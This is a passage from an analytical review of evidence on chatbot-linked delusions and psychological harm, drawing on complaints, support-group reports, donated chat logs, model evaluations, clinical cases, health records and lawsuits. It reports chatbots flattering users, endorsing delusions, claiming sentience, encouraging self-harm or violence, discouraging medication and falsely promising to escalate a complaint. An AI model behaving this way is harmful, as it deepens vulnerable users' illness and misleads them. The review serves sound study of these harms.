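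The ratings differed more when harm had visibly occurred. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Users who regretted acting on Claude's words gave much lower ones, partly because the study counted an action as harmful only if the user regretted it. A man whose girlfriend leaves him over a message that Claude drafted knows what went wrong, but a man who wrongly believes his neighbours are spying on him thinks Claude has helped him by agreeing.

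Reading only the complaints can turn up fewer harmful chats than reading the same number of chats at random. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 20% of ordinary rated chats but only 15% of delusional ones. If 1% of all rated chats are delusional, only about 0.75% of the thumbs-down chats will be.

The ratings don't prove that users prefer to be misled. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more sceptical reply. People who rate chats may also differ from those who don't. Still, if users generally noticed and disliked this kind of harm, we would expect lower ratings.

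Companies also train models on people's preferences, often through a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement. For each prompt, they generated 32 replies and picked the one it scored highest. This barely changed the share of harmful replies. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it did not reliably filter out the harmful ones.

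Even users who realise that something went wrong may not reach anyone at the company. Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that Allan Brooks typed his complaint into the chat itself and got only a false promise from ChatGPT to escalate it.

### Complaints outside the company

Americans can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes complaints about ChatGPT obtained through a public records request, some of which concern mental illness. But the FTC collects complaints of every kind. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counted about 200 against major AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and its headline lists deceptive practices, poor service and sexual content. One complaint published by FedScoop (2025) accuses OpenAI of keeping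 users' data while claiming to delete it, and another is about private chats exposed through shared links.

Two hundred complaints is far fewer than the 560,000 people who OpenAI estimates show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. Few people in a mental health crisis would think of writing to a consumer protection agency, so the low number of complaints doesn't show that nearly all of those people were fine.

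Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, group reports of the same event and make individual events easier to find. They rely heavily on news coverage, so a case that no journalist has written about is unlikely to appear.

The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, collects reports specifically about psychological harm. Its online form has one version for affected users and another for people close to them. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed responses from August 2025 to February 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 185 reports, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

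Pairs of raters with clinical experience found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 reports. The most common theme, in 47 of those 102, was a belief that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 reports, 39 mentioned a hospital admission, 31 a lost job and four a death by suicide.

Users and the people around them described different parts of the problem.

| Feature that raters found in the report | Users' own reports | Reports by others |
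|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight (not recognising that one is unwell) | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Chatbot validated the user's beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |
| Recovery | 8% | 0% |

Relatives see someone withdraw and stop listening to reason, but often haven't read the chat. Users may not recognise a delusion while they still believe it.

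The forms may explain some of the differences. The relatives' form asked directly whether the person had become isolated. Only 9% of relatives' reports mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of users' own reports, but the relatives' form did not ask about diagnoses, so this gap is not evidence that the two groups had different medical histories.

The reports are also hard to classify. Pairs of raters agreed on whether delusions were present 71% of the time (kappa 0.52, only moderate agreement) before a third rater settled disagreements. A short account written months later may not show how firmly the person held a belief. Nobody checked the reports against medical records.

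In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its sycophantic update and gave ChatGPT memory across chats in April, but also that chatbot use was growing. The collection dates could produce a similar peak even if the true rate never changed. A person who fell ill in 2023 may have stopped looking for help by the time the form opened, and someone who fell ill in January 2026 may not have realised it before collection ended.

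### Which cases reach the news

Journalists also select which cases to report. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched mainly Google News for reports that linked a specific person's psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. They found 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases.

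Of 61 news articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital admission. Articles about minors reported a death more often (19 of 21) than articles about adults (17 of 35).

These figures count articles, so a suicide that five newspapers covered counts five times. The search may also have favoured suicides, because two of its five supplementary queries contained the word. Suicide deaths appear in 57% of the coded articles but only 2% of the Human Line support group's reports, while hospital admissions appear in about a fifth of both.

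Lawsuits help to explain which cases reporters choose. Of the 45 articles for which the coders recorded information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues suggest that litigation gives journalists a clear story, named people and documents to quote. Journalists have none of these when a woman spends three weeks in hospital and then goes back to work, so cases like hers may be reported less often.

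Of the 61 coded articles, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied mainly on police or medical records. Only four of all 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation for what happened. An article can therefore be good evidence that a chatbot wrote something dangerous but much weaker evidence about why the person became ill.

### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have long used reports like these. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one in 50,000, so after a drug goes on sale, regulators collect reports from doctors and patients. A few detailed reports of the same unusual reaction can reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

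The number of reports doesn't reveal how common the reaction is. It depends on three quantities:

reports = people exposed × share harmed × share of those harmed who report

Suppose a support group receives 100 reports of harm from a chatbot's users in a year. If 1 in 100 harmed users files a report, 10,000 users were harmed, but if 1 in 10 does, 1,000 were. The reports alone aren't enough to determine which rate is right, and some of them may describe illnesses that the chatbot didn't cause.

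Publicity changes the share of harmed users who report. If a television documentary makes them three times as likely to come forward, the number of reports triples even though nobody else has been hurt. The documentary may also lead people to blame a chatbot for an illness they had attributed to stress.

Drug regulators partly get around the missing rate by checking whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of those about others. If 50 of 1,000 complaints about one chatbot mentioned delusions, compared with 10 of 1,000 about its competitors, the share would be five times as high, enough to justify an investigation. The comparison can still mislead if the press has linked delusions with only one brand.

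No existing collection of chatbot reports is well suited to comparing companies or models on a rare harm. The FTC takes complaints of every kind, but its roughly 200 chatbot complaints are too few. The Human Line Project seeks out people who have been harmed, so it has no ordinary complaints for comparison, and ChatGPT's 68% share of its reports may reflect how many people use ChatGPT. Its form for relatives records which service the person used but not which model, so a family's report of "ChatGPT" could refer to GPT-4o or its replacement.

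Morrin and colleagues fairly describe their findings as "preliminary signal detection". The reports give good reason to test how chatbots respond to users who think the AI is conscious. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations found the same theme without relying on anyone to report it, which makes it less likely that the support group merely attracted people with an unusual interest in AI.

### Nineteen donated chat logs

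A full transcript can show much more than a complaint. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study led by Jared Moore at Stanford, analyses the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots.

The researchers ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026 and advertised it through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. The Human Line Project gave them more logs after removing identifying details, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions. All 19 logs contain signs of delusion because of this selection, so they can't be used to estimate how common delusions are among harmed users.

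The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The longest conversation has 5,067 messages. One participant contributed 31% of all the messages and another 17%, while the shortest log has 125 messages.

The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something that a user or chatbot does in a message. The codes cover sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, self-harm and violence, and the user's mental health. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked every message against them, with the three preceding messages as context. These were some of the main results:

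| What the message does | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarises what the user has written | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies feelings or consciousness | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

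More than 70% of chatbot messages showed at least one sign of sycophancy, but the signs counted include summarizing what the user wrote, which is also common in ordinary chats. Claims of grand significance are more worrying.

The percentages are probably too high overall. In a check on 280 randomly chosen messages, Gemini marked 49 as matches. A majority of human raters agreed with only 19 of those and found six others that it had missed. Across all the codes, Gemini therefore found about twice as many matches as the humans. The size of the error varies between codes, so halving every figure in the table wouldn't correct it.

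Two researchers read every message that Gemini had marked with the most sensitive codes. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked as expressing suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 marked as expressing violent thoughts. The chatbots usually acknowledged the feelings of suicidal users, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of cases. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10% of cases.

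The chatbots did worse with violent thoughts, which they discouraged in only 17% of cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged violence, a third of cases in one place and 17% in another. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then take revenge with her beside him.

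Transcripts are especially useful for showing the order of events. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a long conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic.

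Individual stories show how a belief can persist despite evidence from other people. One user showed a chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence that the AI was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed it and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. A relative might report only that the user had stopped listening.

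Some independent evidence supports the accounts in the logs. Journalists had investigated the real-life events in some cases before referring the participants, and their reporting matched the logs. Interviews with many of the participants also matched the logs. But the researchers had no official diagnoses or systematic information about participants' health afterwards.

The logs may also be incomplete. Eleven participants supplied exports that included dates and model names, while the other eight sent PDFs or Word documents without them. Even in a full ChatGPT export, a conversation splits into branches when a user rewrites a message or asks for another reply, and the researchers kept only one branch of each conversation. They could miss a sensible reply that the user had rejected in favour of a more flattering one.

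### What self-selection rules out

The 19 participants can't be used to estimate how common delusional conversations are, because they, or someone on their behalf, came forward after they were harmed, and nobody knows how many similar people didn't. The sample also provides little evidence about harms other than delusions. Suicidal thoughts appear in about 0.02% of its messages, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% for ChatGPT as a whole, which also counts implicit signs.

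The study also lacks a comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. Suppose a retired engineer spends six hours a day discussing railway history with GPT-4o and stays well. If a third of the replies he gets also describe his ideas as momentous, such praise can't by itself explain why other people became deluded. If only 2% do, the praise looks like a much more likely cause. The researchers warn that their codes also fit ordinary conversations and can't be used to decide which chats are delusional.

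A better study would recruit unharmed people who used the same models for similar lengths of time, and code their logs the same way. The two groups would still differ in who volunteers, but comparing them could show which chatbot behaviours are more common in harmful conversations than in others.

The support group's reports, the press cases and the donated logs are not independent of each other. The Human Line Project supplied both reports and logs, journalists sent people to the log study, and some participants had already appeared in prominent news stories. One person could appear in all three collections. Because the reports and logs are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

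### Testing newer models on the same conversations

Donated logs can be used to test other models, even if the donors are not typical. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned the transcripts of 18 users into 677 test histories, 589 of them unique. Each is a passage of up to 20 messages, chosen because it showed one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

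The test gives a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and asks it to write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores the reply. The researchers then set that reply aside and return to the original transcript, including the original chatbot's replies, for the next message. They repeat this for every user message in the passage.

The table shows how often some of the models behaved in four of these ways, as a percentage of scored replies.

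| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Facilitates violence | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 14.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 0.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 6.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 14.9% | 37.4% |

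The original chatbots' scores are high because the researchers selected passages in which the chatbots had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies but did much better when it answered the same messages again. The original conversations may also have included memories of earlier chats or hidden instructions that the test leaves out. GPT-4o's second attempt is therefore a fairer baseline for newer models than the original transcripts.

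By that standard, GPT-5.4 was a large improvement over GPT-4o, endorsing delusions in about 1% of replies compared with 37%. But newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse on delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference. These models were recent in spring 2026, but companies have since released newer ones.

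A model that rarely endorses delusions can still be unsafe in other ways. The small model Qwen3.5-9B endorsed delusions in only 9% of replies, but it discouraged self-harm in just 6%. In its reasoning, a larger Qwen model often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing, even though the real users had come to believe what they were writing.

Longer conversations made some behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the history, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, up from 30%. The two figures come from partly different conversations, because only long ones have 350 earlier messages to add. In a separate analysis that accounted for how the chatbot had already been behaving, each extra 100 messages raised delusional content by about four percentage points. A company that tests its chatbot only on short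 conversations could therefore underestimate the risk to its heaviest users.

The self-harm test scores every reply in a passage, including replies to messages that may not mention suicide. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 neglected 30% of suicidal messages.

The automated scoring matched human judgements only about 78% of the time in earlier checks. The scoring model is from OpenAI and could favour replies written in a style like its own. OpenAI and Google also helped to fund the research. The results depend on only 18 people, although the main comparisons between models kept the same direction when the researchers left out any one person.

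A bigger limitation is that the users can't respond to the new replies. If GPT-5.4 gently questions a belief on the third message, the test continues with what the user wrote after GPT-4o agreed. In real life the user might have calmed down, argued or switched to a more agreeable chatbot. Moore and colleagues measured how newer models would respond in the middle of someone else's delusional conversation, but not how often such conversations would develop with those models.

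## Clinical cases and health records

The researchers who studied the 19 donated logs had transcripts but no official diagnoses. Doctors usually examine the patient and see how the illness turns out, but they rarely read the chat. In a few published cases, they also had the transcripts.

### Three patients and their chat logs

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and took medication for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She had no history of psychosis or mania. After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she started using GPT-4o for everyday questions and to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

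She spent another sleepless night giving ChatGPT details about her brother and urging it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, where she was agitated and believed that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

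Without the logs, her doctors would have known only that she had delusions about ChatGPT, much as other patients believe the television is sending them messages. The logs show that she raised the idea about her brother herself and that ChatGPT sometimes resisted and sometimes encouraged it. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot played a "facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions.

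We can't tell from the logs whether she would have become ill that week anyway. Lost sleep and stimulants can both contribute to psychosis, and she was taking methylphenidate, a stimulant, for her ADHD. She also described a long-standing tendency to magical thinking. She relapsed three months later, which allows a rough comparison of the two episodes.

| | First episode | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Little sleep because of air travel |
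| Methylphenidate | Taking it | Taking it again after a break |
| Antipsychotic | None before the episode | Stopped after the first hospital stay |
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, which encouraged the belief | GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" |
| Time in hospital | Seven days | Three days |

The second time, her delusions about her brother returned largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports a more coincidental role for the chatbot. But the relapse differed from the first episode because she had just stopped an antipsychotic and already had a belief to return to. Lost sleep, methylphenidate and heavy chatbot use were present both times, and two episodes in one person aren't enough to separate their effects.

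*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes another case in which the doctors had a transcript. The patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event and then slept about five hours over six nights. GPT-4o told him that his brain was "finally unboxed", but also advised him not to leave his job without a plan. His doctors think the drugs are the more likely cause of his mania.

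The transcript is more useful as evidence about his treatment. When the emergency department prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. But he may have had other reasons for disliking the drug, because he later agreed to take it and then stopped against medical advice after his care plan had restricted his chatbot use.

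*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a third case, in which a 13-year-old girl in London arrived at hospital with a fever, confusion, total insomnia and delusions of grandeur. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her symptoms could also have had a physical cause, which doctors investigated extensively. If her parents hadn't looked at her phone, the hospital might have treated her without learning about the chatbot.

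Case reports like these can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion in someone seriously ill, but not how often this happens. Doctors tend to write up unusual patients, and only a few of those patients have a transcript to share.

### 10.7 million Danish notes

Health records cover far more people in much less detail. The Danish study summarised in Aarhus University's *New research* used records from the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region, which serve about 1.4 million people. Østergaard and two colleagues included all 53,974 patients who had contact with these services between September 2022 and June 2025. Staff had written about 10.7 million notes on them.

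The team searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 10 misspellings of each, which they generated with ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes from 126 patients, or about one in every 59,000 notes. Two assessors read them independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 38 patients' notes were compatible with potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use.

Eleven of the 38 cases mainly involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The remaining 16 involved mania, depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder and several other problems, each with fewer than five patients. Danish privacy rules prevented the team from describing individual cases.

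The definition of harm was broad and included having a delusion about a chatbot, using one to count calories obsessively and asking one about suicide methods. Some of these harms can occur even when every reply is sensible. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and one of Pierre's co-authors, gives an example in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*. A colleague's patient describes the same ache to ChatGPT 20 times a day and gets the same appropriate reassurance each time, which may make her anxiety worse. A clinician who knows the patient can spot this pattern.

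The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as for company or to understand their symptoms, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. The figure of 38 in 126, or 30%, is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbot users come to harm, because patients who used ChatGPT without trouble had little reason to mention it and their doctors had little reason to record it.

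The Danish team writes that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect and that the results do not give a rate of harm among patients.

### The Vanderbilt patients

Bergson and colleagues searched the records of a large medical centre in Nashville, Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians there decided to look because they were seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. Hospitals that investigate for this reason may have more cases than average, or staff who are better at noticing them.

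The search began with 578,058 records from 215,712 patients. After a computer search for AI-related keywords and a manual check, 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder remained. Two raters sorted them into three groups:

- 28 patients had "AI psychosis", which the study defined as chatbot use that made psychosis worse.
- 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes did not document any chatbot use.
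- 17 had neutral interactions, such as asking ChatGPT for recipes.

The raters agreed on 86% of classifications, and a third researcher settled the rest. The second group may include some missed cases. A patient who believes that an AI is controlling her thoughts may never have used a chatbot, or she may have used one every night without anyone asking her about it. If everyone in that group had been harmed by a chatbot, the count would double.

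Of the study's 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral group and 29% of those with AI-related delusions. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot offers answers at any hour, and a person who has never been psychotic before may not recognise the danger.

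Hospital record-keeping could produce some of the same difference. A patient who has seen a therapist for years has hundreds of routine notes in which a recipe from ChatGPT might appear. Someone who arrives in a first crisis has only a few notes, nearly all about the crisis. So we would expect neutral mentions to come mainly from long-term patients, even if chatbots were equally risky at every stage of the illness. Age doesn't explain the gap with the neutral group, because the median ages were similar, at 27.5 and 29.

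Most of the 17 patients with a first psychotic episode had a history of psychiatric treatment. Of all 28 patients with AI psychosis, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, and 25 had a history of taking psychiatric medication. Only 11 of the 28 were not first-episode patients, so at least five of the 17 must have had an earlier hospital stay, and at least 14 must have taken medication.

The raters classed 18 of the 28 cases as amplifier cases, in which the chatbot worsened existing symptoms, and three as catalyst cases, in which it set off new ones. In six, the chatbot was the object of the delusion, and one fit no category. The study reserved "catalyst" for previously healthy people, so Pierre's patient, who had depression and anxiety, might not have counted as a catalyst case.

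None of the 28 was a coauthor case, in which user and chatbot develop a harmful story together. The raters may have missed such cases because they worked from clinicians' notes. A note that a patient "has been talking to ChatGPT about her neighbours" doesn't show who wrote which part of the story. Bergson and colleagues call for future studies that include chat logs.

### Percentages that look alike

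The 38 Danish patients make up 0.07% of all patients in the study, the same percentage as OpenAI's estimate for weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues also compared their own rate, 0.013%, to OpenAI's. The table shows that the three figures have little in common.

| | OpenAI | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.013% |
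| People included | ChatGPT users | Psychiatric patients | Mental health patients |
| Period | One week | About 33 months | About 40 months |
| What counts | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in chats | Notes suggesting that chatbot use may have contributed to any of several problems | Notes suggesting that chatbot use worsened psychosis |
| Does the chatbot have to play a part? | No | Possibly | Yes, in the raters' judgement |

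The difference in populations is enough to make the match between the Danish and OpenAI rates suspicious. Psychosis and mania are much more common among the Danish study's psychiatric patients than among ChatGPT users in general. If both studies measured how often people show signs of these conditions, the Danish rate should be far higher, and equal rates would suggest an error in one of the studies.

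OpenAI's 0.07% covers one week, whereas ChatGPT had been available for about 132 weeks when the Danish search ended. Spread evenly over those weeks, the 38 patients would be about 0.0005% of the total per week. This conversion isn't quite fair, since one patient may have been in trouble for months, but it shows how little the match between the two percentages means. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) even gives OpenAI's figure as monthly, an easy mistake that makes the problem seem rarer.

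The rate also depends on how harm is defined. If we count only the 11 Danish patients whose main problem was delusions, it falls to 0.02%, closer to Vanderbilt's. This match is no more meaningful than the first, because the hospitals still used different search terms and different tests for harm.

The Vanderbilt paper also describes its denominator in two ways. Its results give 0.013% as a share of patients receiving mental health care, while its discussion calls the estimate "conditional on" a patient having a psychosis diagnosis. Only the first description fits the figures. The 0.013% is 28 divided by 215,712, and a single medical centre is very unlikely to have had that many patients with psychosis. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains that the researchers discarded records whose main diagnosis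 did not include psychosis. So the diagnosis limited which patients could count as cases, but not the total they were divided by.

If 5% of the 215,712 patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among those patients would be about 0.26%, or 20 times the published figure. The paper does not give the number of patients with psychosis, so readers can't calculate the real rate.

Vanderbilt's 0.013% is closest to OpenAI's other rate, 0.01%, but OpenAI's figure is a share of messages. When a study's rate is compared with two others, it has a good chance of being close to one of them.

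### How a case reaches the records

For a researcher to find a case like Nora's in hospital records, somebody has to mention the chatbot and the doctor has to write it down. The patient must also have reached a hospital, and the search has to match the doctor's words. Each step loses some cases:

cases found = people harmed × share who seek care × share who mention the chatbot × share written down × share the search matches

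Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people in a region. Of these, 30% reach a psychiatric service, and 40% of those patients mention the chatbot. Clinicians record half of the mentions, and the researchers' search matches 80% of the resulting notes, so the researchers find 48 cases. If the service then told its staff to ask every patient about chatbots, 80% might mention theirs and clinicians might record 90% of the mentions. The researchers would then find about 173 cases, 3.6 times as many, although the number of people harmed had not changed.

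This distortion, called ascertainment bias, makes trends hard to interpret. Mentions of chatbots in the Danish notes rose over time. Østergaard told Aarhus University that part of the increase in harmful cases probably reflects greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. He also thinks the study found only a small fraction of the cases.

The low number of mentions supports him. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, but notes that hardly any such estimates exist for patients. Chatbot use was less common in the early part of the Danish study, but even if only 5% of its patients had ever used one for any purpose, that would be about 2,700 people, and only 126 patients' notes mention chatbot use.

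The Danish search would also have missed a note that mentioned only "AI", Gemini or Replika. The Vanderbilt search used a wider set of AI-related keywords, and ChatGPT was the documented product in only 15 of its 28 cases of AI psychosis. A search like the Danish one could have missed many of the other 13, although some of those notes may have contained the word "chatbot".

The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they tell it. A psychiatrist who hears that a patient "uses ChatGPT for advice" may reasonably write nothing down. Nora might say exactly that, because she thinks the van is the problem and only ChatGPT takes it seriously.

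Publicity can lead families to blame a chatbot for an illness that began earlier, so the records can contain false positives while still missing most of the real cases. We can't assume the two errors cancel out, and neither study gives enough information to estimate them.

### What clinicians report

Asking clinicians directly avoids some of these steps, because they may remember things they never wrote down. *The New York Times* interviewed or heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists for an article in January 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health, which summarises it, reports that a forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies the previous year, and that chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking in two of them before the crime. A psychologist at Vanderbilt described seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after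 sustained conversations with AI.

The patients in the newspaper article may already be counted in the case report and the hospital records study. The Vanderbilt psychologist's seven patients could be among the 28 in the records study. The article also mentions a healthcare professional on ADHD medication who came to believe that her dead brother was communicating through a chatbot. She is almost certainly the patient in Pierre's case report.

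The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes a more systematic survey, which the association ran in April 2026. It invited a random sample of licensed psychologists, and 1,242 responded. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% reported that patients were becoming dependent on one, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions. On the positive side, 41% had patients who used a chatbot to reinforce healthy coping skills, and 68% had patients who felt supported or validated by one, though feeling validated may be part of the harm for a patient with a delusion.

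The 15% is a share of psychologists, not of patients. Suppose 100 psychologists each treat 20 patients who use chatbots regularly. If 15 of the psychologists each have one patient with delusions, the survey result is 15%, but only 15 of the 2,000 patients, or 0.75%, are affected. If those 15 psychologists each had four such patients, the result would still be 15%, but 3% of patients would be affected.

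Only 6.3% of the invited psychologists completed the survey. Choosing people at random does little to prevent bias if those with a worrying patient are more likely to reply. Almost all respondents (97%) agreed that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, but far fewer had seen delusions develop in their own patients.

Some specialists have seen very little AI psychosis. Torous, who treats people with psychosis, expected a wave of new patients when he began reading about it, but according to the Harvard Gazette, "the wave never came." His experience is compatible with Vanderbilt's 28 cases in 40 months, which is fewer than one a month at a large medical centre. If 20 clinicians had shared those patients at random, about a quarter would have seen none. In practice, patients in a first episode often go to specialised clinics, so a few clinicians may see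 several cases while most see none.

### Linking chat logs to patient records

The next step is to collect chat logs and medical records from the same people. In January 2026, López González reported plans for such a study in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford University would compare patients' logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, starting later that year. By autumn, Sarma's team was inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatry clinics to send in their logs, he told UCSF Magazine. The team had not yet reported any results.

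Sarma wants to know whether heavy chatbot use is a symptom of psychosis, triggers it or worsens an existing illness. He has a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Dated chat logs could help distinguish these explanations. If a patient's chats grew longer only after her family noticed other symptoms, heavy use would look more like a symptom. If the long chats came first, they could have triggered or worsened the illness, but they could also be a symptom of early psychosis, which can be hard to notice.

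The study could also provide the comparison group that the research on donated logs lacked, because clinics treat many people who use chatbots without becoming deluded. But a patient who thinks ChatGPT is spying on him may not want to hand over his chats, and patients can't export conversations they have deleted. The study also won't include people who never seek treatment.

Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that could predict a crisis. López González reports that companies could then use them to restrict access or, if the user is a child, alert parents. Markers that work well in a clinic may work badly on a whole platform. Suppose a marker appears in the logs of 80% of patients with psychosis and only 2% of other patients. In a clinic where one patient in five has psychosis, about 91% of patients with the marker would have psychosis. If 0.07% of ChatGPT users had psychosis and the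 marker worked equally well, under 3% of users with the marker would have psychosis.

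## Evidence from lawsuits

The UCSF researchers need patients who are willing to share their chats. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to produce them, along with internal messages and test results that patients don't have. But this takes a long time, and most of what the public knows about these lawsuits comes from the initial complaints.

### From complaint to verdict

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers set out what they say happened and why the defendant is to blame. The lawyers choose which facts to include, and nobody has tested their claims when the complaint is filed.

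Quotations from chats are usually the most reliable part of a lawsuit, because the company has its own copy and could expose an invented one. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes messages from the last morning of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide. When he indicated that it was time to end his life, ChatGPT sent him a farewell that ended "you did good". If the quotation is accurate, it is hard to imagine a context that would excuse the reply, though the quotation doesn't show how he became suicidal.

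Lawyers' counts and descriptions need more caution. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. That count doesn't separate the boy's words from the chatbot's or account for the length of the sessions. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) write that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the complaint dates the change to when he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius. Both accounts can be true if he brought up the book and ChatGPT brought up the suffering. Someone with the full log could check who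 went further at each step.

OpenAI's reply is just as selective as the evidence from Adam Raine's parents. It counts the times ChatGPT told him to seek help, over the same months of chats in which his parents counted self-harm flags.

If the company asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would justify a claim. A ruling that the case may proceed therefore does not confirm any of those facts. Many of the records the two sides exchange in discovery are more trustworthy than a complaint because employees wrote them before anyone sued. However, the public generally sees only the records that a party files with the court and the judge leaves unsealed. At a trial, witnesses testify under oath, the other side questions them, and a jury or judge decides which account to believe.

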